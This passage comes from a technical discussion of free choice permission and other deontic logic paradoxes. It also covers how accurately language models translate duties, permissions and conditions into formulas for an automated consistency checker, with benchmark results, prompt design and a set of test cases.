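2. Pa, because axiom D turns Oa into ¬O¬a, which is the definition of Pa.
3. P(a ∨ ¬a), by inheritance.
4. P¬a, by the new axiom.
5. By definition, P¬a means ¬O¬¬a, which is equivalent to ¬Oa and contradicts line 1.

The checker would therefore report an inconsistency in every list that contains a duty. In SDL even an empty list fails, because every theorem is obligatory and so there is always at least one duty.

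Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show that the first derivation works in any logic where permissions obey the inheritance rule, so it does not depend on SDL's definition of permission. Part of the problem remains even without that rule. The formula a is equivalent to (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b), so if equivalent formulas are interchangeable, Pa and the axiom give P(a ∧ b). For example, permission to order soup would imply permission to order soup and leave without paying.

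### Free choice as an implicature

Many philosophers and linguists accept line 2 of the first derivation but reject line 3. They treat free choice as an *implicature*, something a hearer infers from the speaker's choice of words and not from their literal meaning. The guest can reason roughly as follows. The host knows which drinks are available. If only tea were allowed, he would have said "you may have tea", which is shorter and more informative. The same goes for coffee, so both must be allowed.

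Schulz (2005), in *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission*, derives the inference from two assumptions of this kind: that the speaker follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as giving as much information as the hearer needs, and that the speaker knows which obligations and permissions hold. On this account, line 3 fails because nobody *said* that the guest may have tea or burn down the kitchen, so there is no choice of words to reason from.

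The main evidence for this view comes from negation. "You may not have tea or coffee" normally forbids both drinks. If "you may have tea or coffee" literally meant that each is allowed, its negation would mean only that at least one is not allowed. SDL gets the negative sentence right, because ¬P(t ∨ c) is equivalent to O¬(t ∨ c), which entails both O¬t and O¬c.

Aloni argues that free choice differs from a standard implicature. "I read some novels" suggests that the speaker did not read them all, but she can add "in fact I read them all" without sounding odd. Children learn to draw that inference late and adults need extra time for it, whereas children draw free choice inferences early and adults take no longer over them than over literal meaning. People also treat free choice as part of what someone said. If a mother tells her son that he may do his homework or help his father in the kitchen,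 and the father sends him off to do homework, the son can protest that his mother said he could help.

Free choice also occurs inside larger sentences. "All of the boys may go to the beach or to the cinema" gives each boy both options, which is hard to explain by reasoning about the utterance as a whole. Some newer theories therefore derive implicatures inside a sentence, but they need a further principle to prevent this under negation.

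A translator who accepts the implicature account should record P(t ∨ c) as the literal content and list Pt and Pc as assumptions about what the speaker meant. The translator should withdraw these assumptions if the speaker turns out not to know the rules.

### Changing the meaning of "or" or "may"

Other theorists keep line 3 and reject line 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* (2016) notes that "you may go to the beach" does not seem to imply "you may go to the beach or the cinema". Some accounts treat "or" as introducing a list of alternatives, and a "may" sentence as true only if every alternative on the list is permitted. Line 2 then fails, because nobody has permitted the guest to burn down the kitchen. But these accounts usually give the wrong result for "you may not have tea or coffee", since denying that every alternative is permitted does not forbid them all.

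It might seem that we could fix this with a second rule, that ¬P(a ∨ b) forbids both a and b. Goldstein (2019), in *Free choice and homogeneity*, shows that free choice conflicts with several classical principles, apparently including this one:

1. ¬Pa, because the guest may not have coffee.
2. ¬P(a ∨ b), because P(a ∨ b) would give Pa by free choice.
3. ¬Pb, by the rule about negation.

Running the first derivation backwards now shows that a single ban forbids everything. Goldstein solves this by proposing that "you may do a or b" presupposes that the two options have the same status, either both permitted or both forbidden. This preserves both free choice and the rule about negation, but a chain of valid steps no longer always makes a valid argument.

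In a recent account, Aloni attributes the free choice inference to *neglect-zero*, people's tendency to ignore situations that make a sentence true only because something is empty. For example, "Every square is black" is true of a picture without squares, but hardly anyone would think of such a picture on hearing it.

The formal version evaluates sentences at sets of worlds. A set supports "tea or coffee" if we can divide it into two parts, one where every world has tea and one where every world has coffee. Normally one part may be empty, so a set of worlds that all have tea and no coffee still supports it. Neglect-zero requires both parts to be non-empty. "You may have tea or coffee" then requires at least one permitted world with tea and one with coffee, which gives Pt and Pc.

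The extra requirement has no effect under negation. Denying "tea, and the set is not empty" amounts to "no tea, or the set is empty", and the second option adds nothing because "no tea" is already true throughout an empty set. The sentence therefore still forbids both drinks. Aloni can also explain the error in Kamp's derivation. Line 2 establishes only the literal P(a ∨ b), but line 3 needs the version with the extra requirement.

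The drawback is that two equivalent formulas can have non-equivalent negations, whereas an ordinary solver treats equivalent formulas as interchangeable everywhere. Aloni also considers the objection that the logic stipulates what happens under negation without explaining it, and replies that the stipulations reflect how speakers reject statements. This dispute matters little for a checker. When a and b are simple statements, the strengthened P(a ∨ b) holds in exactly the same non-empty sets as Pa ∧ Pb, so a translator can write the two permissions separately and use an ordinary solver.

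### Strong permission as a separate operator

In SDL a permission is just the absence of a ban. Philosophers call this *weak permission* and distinguish it from *strong permission*, which requires a norm that explicitly permits the act. Governatori and Rotolo give strong permission its own operator, Pₛ, which they do not define in terms of O. It implies weak permission but does not obey the inheritance rule. It also has a guarded form of free choice:

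- If Pₛ(a ∨ b) holds and a is forbidden, then Pₛb.
- If Pₛ(a ∨ b) holds and neither a nor b is forbidden, then Pₛa and Pₛb.

The guard prevents a permission from contradicting a ban, but it also hides the conflict over coffee. From Pₛ(t ∨ c) and O¬c, the first rule derives Pₛt, and the checker reports nothing wrong, just as in SDL. Governatori and Rotolo intend this, because they assume that conflicts between norms have been settled before anyone derives obligations and permissions. Their rules suit a program that tells a guest what she may drink, but a program that looks for inconsistencies would have to report the conflict first.

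The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another version from logics of action, in which an action is strongly permissible if performing it always leads to an acceptable outcome. Free choice then needs no axiom, because if every way of having tea or coffee is acceptable, so is every way of having tea. Line 2 fails, since burning down the kitchen is not acceptable. But "every way of having tea" includes stealing it from another guest, so under this definition having tea is not strongly permissible either. *Free choice permission is strong permission* (Asher and Bonevac 2005) allows for such exceptions by using a logic in which further information can cancel a conclusion.

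A separate permission operator is worth having when a code distinguishes what it explicitly permits from what it merely does not mention, but it is not needed for permissions such as "tea or coffee".

### Speakers who do not say which

Sometimes "or" does not offer a choice. A guest who half remembers the host's instructions might tell another, "You may have tea or coffee, but I don't know which." This means only that at least one of the drinks is allowed, so P(t ∨ c) is the right translation. In *Expressing permission*, William Starr discusses a speaker who presumably knows the answer but withholds it: "Members may vote for Anderson or Brady, but I won't tell you which." The translation is the same whether the last clause selects a different reading of the sentence, as some theorists think, or removes a premise from the hearer's reasoning, as others think.

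If the speaker says "I don't *care* which" instead of "I don't know which", the hearer has the choice. Aloni, following Fusco, explains the difference by the words the speaker leaves out. "I don't know which" is short for "I don't know which you *may* have", and "I don't care which" is short for "I don't care which you have".

Word order also affects whether people infer a free choice. Aloni reports experiments by Cremers and colleagues that compared "We may either eat the cake or the ice cream" with "Either we may eat the cake or the ice cream". With the second sentence, but not the first, people's willingness to infer a free choice depended on whether they thought the speaker knew the rules. SDL cannot represent this difference because in SDL P(a ∨ b) and Pa ∨ Pb are equivalent.

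The source of a sentence is often a better guide than its grammar to whether "or" gives a free choice. "You may park here for one hour" can grant a permission if an official says it, or report one if a passer-by does. Someone who grants a permission almost certainly knows what it allows, so free choice is a sensible default for a rule book or a host's offer. A second-hand report needs more care, because the speaker may not know which option is allowed.

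### Splitting the permission during translation

The most practical repair leaves SDL alone and settles the meaning of each sentence before the solver sees it:

- If the sentence offers a choice, write Pa and Pb.
- If the speaker does not know or will not say which option is allowed, write P(a ∨ b).
- If the sentence denies a permission, as in "you may not have tea or coffee", write ¬P(a ∨ b).
- If the text does not settle the matter, ask the user whether the person may pick either option.

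The table compares this with the two simpler policies. In the second row, d stands for "the guest pays for her drink".

| Commitments | P(t ∨ c), no axiom | With the axiom | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may have tea or coffee"; no coffee | Consistent (missed conflict) | Inconsistent | Inconsistent: Pc contradicts O¬c |
| "You may have tea or coffee"; Od | Consistent | Inconsistent (false alarm) | Consistent |
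| "You may have tea or coffee, but I don't know which"; no coffee | Consistent | Inconsistent (false alarm) | Consistent, and Pt follows |
| "You may not have tea or coffee"; "you may have tea" | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent: ¬P(t ∨ c) rules out Pt |

The repair gives the correct result in all four cases. The axiom produces the correct result in the first and last cases only because it makes everything inconsistent. In the third case, the ban on coffee is the information the speaker lacked.

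The split applies only to sentences that somebody wrote, so it does not add permissions based on formulas the solver derives. The solver can still derive P(t ∨ b) from Pt, where b stands for burning down the kitchen, but Pb does not follow. The problem returns if the program prints the derived formula as "you may have tea or burn down the kitchen" and a language model translates that sentence back into logic. The model would treat the sentence as an offer and add Pb to the list. A program that sends conclusions through a language model should therefore keep the original formulas, and its filter for derived duties with "or" should also cover permissions.

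A translator must also check for negation before splitting. If a program replaced P(t ∨ c) with Pt ∧ Pc inside "you may not have tea or coffee", it would get ¬(Pt ∧ Pc), which is consistent with a permission to have tea. The program would then miss the conflict in the last row of the table. Translators working from other languages need extra care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for many speakers of Hungarian, Russian, Italian and French, the counterpart of "we didn't close the door or the window" means only that one of the two stayed open.

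Duties with "or" often allow a choice too. "You must call an ambulance or give first aid" normally lets the witness decide, so it translates as O(a ∨ b) together with Pa and Pb. Without the two permissions, a separate ban on first aid would turn the choice into a duty to call an ambulance without producing a contradiction.

When checking consistency, the program has to ask about an unclear sentence only if reading it as two separate permissions, Pa and Pb, produces a conflict. Together, Pa and Pb entail the weaker reading, P(a ∨ b), so a list that is consistent with them is also consistent with the weaker reading. If the program also gives advice, it has to ask whenever the advice depends on which reading is used.

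### Both drinks, and other gaps

Pt and Pc do not settle whether the guest may have both drinks. P(t ∧ c) does not follow, because one ideal world may have only tea and another only coffee. O¬(t ∧ c) does not follow either. This is correct, because hosts differ and the sentence does not say whether this one allows both. If the answer matters, the translator has to find out and add P(t ∧ c) or O¬(t ∧ c). Quantities cause a similar problem. Governatori and Rotolo mention a patient with stomach trouble who may eat one cookie, which does not mean that he may eat several. A single letter for "he eats a cookie" cannot express this limit.

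A ban on doing both also needs the right scope. In another of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, etiquette allows dinner guests to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. They write the ban as two rules, e → O¬s and s → O¬e, where e means that the guest eats and s that she speaks. With unrestricted free choice, a guest who starts eating is both permitted and forbidden to speak, so they conclude that free choice needs a guard. But much of this conflict comes from the narrow scope of O in the two rules. If we write the ban as O¬(e ∧ s), it is consistent with Pe and Ps even while the guest is eating. To determine whether she may speak now, the program has to include her eating in the condition. In a logic of ranked worlds, it then follows that she ought not to speak.

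Conditions on the permission are harder to recover. Aloni cites an example from Kaufmann in which someone may have the cake or the ice cream, depending on which of them John took. The sentence states two conditional permissions but leaves out the conditions, so it sounds at first like an offer. In "you may have soup or salad if you order a main course", the condition could apply to both dishes or only to the salad. Splitting the permission in two forces the translator to choose a reading but doesn't show which one is right.

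An "or" in the "if" part of a duty raises a related problem. "If you borrow or steal a car, you ought to return it" applies to thieves as well as borrowers. With the two-place operator, O(r|b ∨ s) concerns only the best worlds where someone borrows or steals a car. If no one steals a car in those worlds, the formula implies nothing about what a thief ought to do. The translator should also split this sentence into O(r|b) and O(r|s).

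## How well language models translate moral sentences

In an automated checker, a language model has to sort the commitments and fill in their conditions before the solver starts. Researchers have tested whether models recognise a duty, whether they give it the right conditions, which inferences about "ought" and "may" they accept, and how often their formulas lead to a finished proof. Most of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates probably overstate how often a current model fails, but the kinds of error are still useful for designing prompts.

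### Recognising a duty

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked several models whether sentences were "deontic", with and without words such as "must" and "should". They used 445 sentences about duties and 445 everyday sentences that state no duty. GPT-4o called only 6% of the sentences about duties and 2% of the everyday sentences deontic in their original form. Adding one of these words raised the figures to 99% and 98%.

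People also rely on these words, but less than GPT-4o does. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding the word raised people's average rating of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

Some of this effect comes from the question the models were asked. "You should take an umbrella" is grammatically deontic, even if nobody has a duty to carry one. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added word, though some other models still answered yes.

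Both errors affect a consistency check. If the model writes O for "a picnic list should include sandwiches", it adds a duty that can make the checker report a conflict that isn't there. If it overlooks a duty because the speaker never says "must", the checker can miss a real conflict. Giving the models two positive and two negative labelled examples, and instructing them to explain their reasoning, reduced the average share of everyday sentences they misjudged from 88% to 28%, while they still recognised 95% of the real duties.

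Small models also confuse permission with obligation. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) describes a program that turns a university's policies into constraints that software can check. The program uses Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The model sorted 443 rules into obligations, permissions and prohibitions with 86.9% accuracy, but it classified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same rules reached 90.3% accuracy.

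Mistral recognised hardly any permissions in 200 lease clauses. Its F1 score for permissions, which combines the share of permissions it found with the share of its permission labels that were correct, was 0.038 out of 1. Leases grant permissions with the phrase "Tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of a duty.

### Conditions and exceptions

Larger models seldom make that mistake, but they have more trouble with conditions. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had eight models translate 22 passages on complaints from an Australian telecommunications code. The target was defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules override weaker ones. They scored the translations with six questions:

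1. Does the translation cover everything in the passage?
2. Is each rule well formed?
3. Does it match the meaning of the text?
4. Are the words for "obligatory", "permitted", "forbidden" and "not" in the right places?
5. Are the conditions right?
6. Do the names of facts and actions make sense, and does the model reuse them where appropriate?

A rule's score is the share of questions 2 to 6 that it passes, and once it fails one, it fails all the later ones. A rule that turns a permission into a duty passes only questions 2 and 3, so it scores 2/5. The passage's score is the average of its rules' scores, halved if the translation left something out.

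Horner and colleagues also compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written for the same passages.

| Model | Rules written | Conclusion matches an expert's rule | Conditions match too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 42 | 31 |
| o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 51 | 39 | 30 |

In these comparisons, the models labelled every duty, permission and prohibition correctly. Horner and colleagues show only one example of a permission turning into a duty, and it came from an early version of the prompt. But about a fifth to a quarter of the rules with the right conclusion had the wrong conditions.

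Some of these mismatches may not be errors, because experts disagree too. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same copyright provisions. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After settling on a shared vocabulary, they agreed on 26% to 53%.

Some of the clearer errors involved exceptions. The code forbids a supplier from closing a complaint unless the customer consents or the supplier has followed certain clauses. One translation included the four permissions to close a complaint but omitted the ban. If another rule required staff to close every complaint within a week, the checker would miss the conflict.

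Another translation included the ban but repeated all four exceptions in its conditions. Horner and colleagues count this as a mistake because in their logic the permissions already limit the ban. In SDL, the translator would have to write the exceptions into the ban. A prompt therefore has to state where exceptions belong in the target logic.

The examples in a prompt can also blur the distinction. One example in Horner and colleagues' prompt is a ban on disclosing personal information "except as required to manage a Complaint with the TIO", the industry's ombudsman. The sample translation includes a *duty* to disclose it when the ombudsman requests it. The clause only limits the ban, though the code's drafters may have intended such a duty.

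The prompt includes no notation for ranking rules or for the chains that express contrary-to-duty obligations in this logic, so a model could translate "if the supplier has missed the deadline, it must apologise" only as an ordinary conditional duty.

Kaewsawee and colleagues mention Chisholm's and Ross's paradoxes, but they class contrary-to-duty obligations as "conditional exceptions", along with clauses that let an official waive a requirement. Their program records that one rule "overrides" another and leaves later software to use this information. It found 12 such relations in the university's rules. If any of them links a contrary-to-duty obligation to the duty it depends on, software that applied the override would cancel the broken duty, as if the owner of an inland cottage owed no fine for a fence because it was white.

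Models sometimes misjudge what would break a conditional duty. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wason selection task, in which one has to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether anyone has broken a rule. In one problem, a guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, and the cards read "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving". Only three of nine models made the right choices, "sunny" and "guard leaving". Three others, including Llama 3.3 70B, chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", although a guard who unlocks the door cannot be breaking the rule. The paper presents this problem as an example of an error, so it does not show how common the error is. But a model that makes this error may well define the breach of a duty wrongly.

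### Judgements about "or" and "if"

Ozeki and colleagues tested inferences instead of translations. They gave models 640 problems covering eleven patterns and asked whether a conclusion follows from a premise. For "or", they counted the answers of ordinary speakers as correct, not those of SDL, so the correct response to Ross's inference is to reject it. The table shows how often each of five models from 2024 rejected it, first without examples and then with one worked example for each pattern.

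| Model | No examples | One example per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 67.5% | 82.5% |

The worked example was Ross's letter example, and every test problem of this pattern had the same answer. A model could therefore succeed by copying the example's verdict whenever it saw the pattern, and Ozeki and colleagues suspect superficial pattern matching.

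In their table, the headings of the columns for free choice and its reverse are almost certainly swapped. As printed, the table gives GPT-4o 57% on the free choice inference and 90% on rejecting the reverse step, from "you may do a" to "you may do a or b". But their text says that the models do well on free choice and tend to accept the reverse step, and an example in the paper supports the text. In that example, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B all accept the step from "You may eat cake" to "You may eat cake or cookies", yet the table gives all three a perfect score on problems of that kind.

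With the headings corrected, the models accepted the free choice inference in 70% to 100% of the problems when given no examples. This is encouraging for a translator that has to split "you may have tea or coffee" into two permissions. But Llama 3.3 70B also accepted the reverse step every time. Together, the two steps make up Kamp's derivation, in which permission to have tea implies permission to burn down the kitchen.

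GPT-4o also struggled with simpler steps. It inferred "may" from "must" in only 57% of the problems, although it always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Some problems expressed permission as "you can choose to". For example, GPT-4o refused to infer from a duty to look after one's health that one can choose to do so. This refusal seems right, because "can choose to" suggests that one may also decline.

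Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not always help, and it lowered GPT-4o's score on the step from "not permitted to" to "obligatory not to" from 72% to 32%. These two expressions are equivalent by definition in SDL, so a model only needs to identify the prohibition, and a program can write the formula. GPT-4o also scored lower on problems that contradict common sense (72%) than on problems that fit it (94%), although commitments of the first kind are among those that people most need to check.

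In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, the same group (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 200 problems. Four were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. All seven agreed with everyday judgement on Ross's inference less than half the time, and they did better on free choice.

The reasoning models almost always accepted the inference from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". This inference is valid for the material conditional, and the same step made Chisholm's conditional duties redundant. A reasoning model that reviews a translation may therefore not flag that redundancy as an error.

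Instructions only partly changed these habits. When the prompt asked for everyday standards, the two gpt-oss models still gave answers that matched formal logic about as often as they matched ordinary speakers' judgments. Instructions moved models towards formal logic much more easily.

In a checker, the solver draws the inferences, so a model that accepts Ross's inference can still write a correct formula for "you must mail the letter". Accepting such inferences does more harm when the model translates conclusions back into English or judges whether a translation is faithful.

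### Completed proofs in four logics

Farjami and colleagues compared four target logics by having GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translate 103 cases into each. When a proof failed, the program allowed up to three rounds of repair. In the table, "completed" means that the program eventually proved the conclusion.

| Target logic | Completed, GPT-4o | Completed, DeepSeek | Syntax errors, GPT-4o | Syntax errors, DeepSeek |
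|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.81% | 42.72% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| SDL | 77.67% | 76.70% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| Åqvist's system E | 51.46% | 60.19% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 74.76% | 61.17% | 5.8% | 19.4% |

SDL did best with both models, and the two logics with a two-place operator produced more syntax errors. But with GPT-4o, SDL led Carmo and Jones's logic by only 80 cases to 77. That lead came mainly from 24 cases about how notions such as obligation and permission relate, where SDL had 22 completed proofs and Carmo and Jones's logic had 15. On the 47 bioethics cases, Carmo and Jones's logic had more completed proofs than SDL, 39 to 36.

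These scores do not show that SDL is safe for a consistency checker, because the dataset has no group of cases about contrary-to-duty obligations, the main problem the two-place operator is meant to solve. The dataset does include cases of factual and deontic detachment and treats both as correct, but Chisholm's sentences become contradictory in a logic that allows both.

A completed proof may also depend on a premise that the model added. In one case, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the program has to prove that he ought to get it. The proof failed with the first three logics in the table. With Carmo and Jones's logic, GPT-4o succeeded after adding the premise that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. This is a reasonable moral view, and the program is meant to complete explanations. But a consistency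 checker that added such a premise would be testing a commitment that the user never made.

The published prompt for SDL has two further problems. It specifies the arrow for conditionals, but not whether O should cover the whole conditional or only its second part. It also provides no way to assert a formula except by making it true in every world. As with Jones's staying at home, a breach asserted this way contradicts the duty, so the program's consistency check would treat an ordinary broken promise as an error to repair. A prompt for SDL should limit assertions about what people did to the actual world.

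### Newer models

Research on mathematics gives some idea of what newer models can do. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests how well models translate 227 university-level statements into the language of the proof assistant Lean. One system wrote formulas that Lean accepted as well formed for 87.2% of the statements, but judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to real errors.

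GPT-5.2, which judged the translations, accepted those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 for 83% of the statements each, compared with 21% for its own translations in a single attempt. A closer review found only four real errors among 54 rejected translations. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in this review, but the researchers had validated the procedure against human judgements.

Current models will therefore probably make few of the syntax errors that Farjami and colleagues recorded. Progress in mathematics is a weaker guide to how well models will handle ambiguous rules, because a theorem usually has one intended meaning, while a museum's notice about photographs may have several. Tests on legal rules are less encouraging. *DeonticBench* (2026) has 6,232 tasks that require applying statutes and policies to cases. All eleven models tested struggled with the hardest tasks, and more reasoning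 effort did not consistently help.

Passing a solver's tests is weak evidence that a moral translation is faithful, just as passing Lean's checks is in mathematics. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used Gemma-4 31B, a 2026 model, to translate their dilemmas from novels. The share of translations that passed the solver's tests measures only how often two formulas clash in the required way, not how often they match the novel.

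None of these studies tested whether a model, given a duty and a later conditional sentence, can tell if the conditional states an exception or a contrary-to-duty obligation. They also did not measure which scope models choose for Chisholm's sentences, or whether models detect that a duty depends on what the agent knows, as in the miners case. A high score on "must" and "may" does not show that a model can distinguish exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations.

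### What to ask the model for

The errors suggest leaving the final formulas to an ordinary program, which can build them from a record that the model fills in for each sentence. Kaewsawee and colleagues use fixed templates in this way for their last step, and all 351 constraints that came from well-formed formulas had the right structure. Templates give every conditional duty the same form, so the model never has to choose a scope.

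| Field | What the model enters | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The exact words it is translating | Added or missing commitments |
| Type | Duty, ban, permission, fact or mere advice | Reading "should" or "shall" as a duty |
| Act | A name from a shared list | Two names for one act, which hide a conflict |
| Condition | Each part separately, and whether the agent will know it | Wrong conditions; cases like the miners |
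| Earlier duty | The number of the duty that this sentence affects, if any | Exceptions without the rule they limit |
| Relation | Applies after a breach, exception, rival duty, replacement or unclear | Treating a breach as an exception |
| Still at fault? | Whether someone who follows this sentence has still broken the earlier duty | The same |
| "Or" | Free choice, unknown to the speaker or unclear | Missed conflicts about permissions |
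| May refrain? | Whether a permission includes permission not to act | Reading more or less into "may" than the speaker meant |

The shared list of names matters because a solver treats "apologise" and "say sorry" as unrelated unless someone has linked them. In a test on 15 data protection rules, Kaewsawee and colleagues found that such a list raised the number of exact matches with the standard vocabulary from 1 to 11. But when Horner and colleagues gave models a list of names from earlier passages, the models also used those names where they did not fit. Each name should therefore have a short definition, and the model should be free to propose new names.

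The model will probably do better if it fills in the whole record at once. When Horner and colleagues used one model to extract the names and another to write the rules, the results were worse than their best single-step results, mainly because of errors in the names.

The examples in the prompt should include pairs of similar sentences with different answers. "If there is a fence, it must be white" and "if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence" make a good pair because both begin with "if" and affect the ban on fences. With only one example of each pattern, a model can choose an answer by matching the wording, as may have happened with Ross's letter.

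For the museum's notice, "No photographs. If you take photographs, do not use a flash", the record of the second sentence should list its type as a ban, its act as using a flash and its condition as taking photographs. It should also list the first sentence as the earlier duty, and mark both its relation to that duty and the question of fault as unclear. The program would then ask the user whether a visitor who takes a photograph without a flash has broken the rules.

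Letting a model answer "unclear" may not be enough. In the 2026 tests by Ozeki and colleagues, most models hardly ever chose "undetermined", while one chose it for up to 95% of the problems in a pattern. A prompt could require the model to write out both readings and quote the words that rule one of them out. If the model cannot quote any, the program itself would record "unclear". This method is also untested, but it gives the user something specific to check.

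## Testing a pipeline and reading its verdicts

A designer can test a prompt like this and the rest of the pipeline before anyone relies on the results. The deontic paradoxes make good test cases because people largely agree about what should follow from them. Hatschka and colleagues call them sanity checks for existing systems.

### Cases with known answers

The last five rows of the table are controls, in which the commitments really do conflict.

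| Case | Expected verdict | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A broken promise | Consistent, one breach | A contradiction, or no record of the breach |
| Chisholm's four sentences | Consistent, one breach; Jones ought not to tell | A contradiction, a duty to tell, or a duty to turn up unannounced |
| Dogs and warning signs | Consistent, one breach; there ought to be a sign | A contradiction that only different dates remove |
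| Asparagus | Consistent, no breach | A conflict, a breach, or a proof that no host serves asparagus |
| A white fence, inland and by the sea | Consistent, a breach inland only | The same answer for both cottages |
| Ross's letter | Consistent; burning the letter fulfils nothing | "Mail it or burn it" in the report, or marked as fulfilled |
| The Good Samaritan | Consistent | A duty that a thief rob Smith |
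| The gentle murder | Consistent, one breach | A contradiction, or a duty to kill |
| The miners | Consistent; block neither shaft | A contradiction, or a proof of where the miners are |
| "Tea or coffee"; the guest ought to pay | Consistent | A contradiction, or permission to burn down the kitchen |
| Exam grades, with no A available | Consistent; a B is acceptable | A duty to get a C |
| "Tea or coffee"; no coffee | Conflict | "Consistent" |
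| Ann's two promises about Jones | Unresolved conflict | "Consistent", or a duty to burn down the library |
| The lunch date and the choking child | Conflict, settled in the child's favour | "Consistent", or the same report as for Ann |
| If Jones stays, he ought to tell and ought not to tell | Conflict | "Consistent", because the program never tested the case where he stays |
| Report errors and apologise; never apologise | Conflict | "Consistent" |

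A program that always answered "consistent" would give the right basic verdict in the first eleven rows, so the controls matter as much as the paradoxes. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their dilemmas by checking that the agent can fulfil each duty alone but not both, and the same test makes it easy to write more controls.

Running every case twice, once from the English sentences and once from correct hand-written formulas, helps locate errors. If only the first run fails, the error is in the translation, and if both fail, it is in the logic or the queries.

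The famous examples appear in so many books and papers that a language model may simply reproduce a textbook translation. The tester should change the story and the wording too. Nokhiz and colleagues used three wordings for each combination of scenario and moral theory, which seems a sensible minimum here.

### Four checks

Most programs already check for *consistency*. The check catches real conflicts, as well as mixed scopes, exceptions the translator left out of the older rule, and duties written as bare facts. The program has to run this check under each condition separately, because many conflicts arise only in special circumstances.

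*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of 233 rules for nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress and a drone that treats diseased trees. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others had written the rules and reviewed them by hand. The solver still found 20 conflicts, each among two or three rules, and each depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 facts the rules mention about the surroundings. The people who wrote the rules judged all 20 conflicts to be real. They also co-wrote the paper, so their praise for the tool deserves some caution, but they had missed these conflicts in their own review.

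A set of sentences is *independent* if none of them follows from the others, which the program can test by negating one sentence at a time. This test catches the three consistent but faulty renderings of Chisholm's set. The program should also test whether the duties alone prove or disprove a stated fact, since no list of duties should imply that Jones goes or that the host does not serve asparagus. Some redundancy is harmless, but it is still worth checking. Feng and colleagues found eight redundant rules, and the people responsible said none was intentional.

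*Breach and present duty* is a pair of queries that the program runs after adding the fact of a violation. The first identifies which duty the agent has broken, and the second identifies what the agent ought to do now. A program that switches off a broken duty can answer only the second. A program with a two-place operator may answer the second wrongly if it leaves the violation out of the condition. The rule language that Feng and colleagues use also needs this check, because it marks fallback duties with "otherwise" and counts a rule as fulfilled if the agent breaks the first duty and then meets the fallback. Someone who broke a promise and then apologised would therefore have no recorded breach.

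*Unrelated duties* are a sign of deontic explosion. The program adds a new letter, z, that occurs in none of the commitments, and tests whether Oz follows. If it does, everything is obligatory, since z could stand for anything. The program should also test whether O(z|p) follows for each condition p on the list, because some logics, including Carmo and Jones's original system, explode only after a breach. Testing whether Pz follows will detect a free choice axiom in the same way.

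Testing with a new letter can miss a milder explosion, in which the unwanted duty is one of the options already listed. The table includes the exam grades for this reason. Kjos-Hanssen retells the exam case with James, who would most like to marry Alice, would also be happy with her sister Beatrice, and would rather stay single than marry Deirdre. The logic implies that if James cannot marry Alice, he ought to stay single.

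### A promise, an apology and a letter

The following list contains a false alarm and a missed conflict:

1. Keep your promises.
2. If you keep one, do not apologise.
3. If you break one, apologise.
4. If you break one, you may apologise by letter or in person.
5. If you break one, do not write letters.
6. You broke the promise.

Let k stand for "you keep the promise", a for "you apologise", l for "you apologise by letter", p for "you apologise in person" and w for "you write a letter". The program also needs three implications, which hold in every world: l → w, l → a and p → a. Without the first, it could not connect commitment 5 to apologies.

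A naive translation into SDL might be:

1. Ok
2. O(k → ¬a)
3. ¬k → Oa
4. ¬k → P(l ∨ p)
5. ¬k → O¬w
6. ¬k

Commitment 2 has wide scope here and commitment 3 has narrow scope, as in WN. The wording does not call for this difference, but it can easily creep in when a language model translates one sentence at a time. The contradiction follows in three steps:

7. Axiom K, applied to lines 2 and 1, gives O¬a.
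8. Lines 6 and 3 give Oa.
9. By axiom D, Oa implies ¬O¬a, which contradicts line 7.

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and its unsat core may well consist of 1, 2, 3 and 6. A user who responds by deleting a commitment only makes things worse:

- Without 1, the rest implies O¬k, so you ought to break your promises.
- Without 2, you ought to keep the promise and apologise.
- Without 3, the set is still unsatisfiable, because O¬a also rules out the permission to apologise in line 4.

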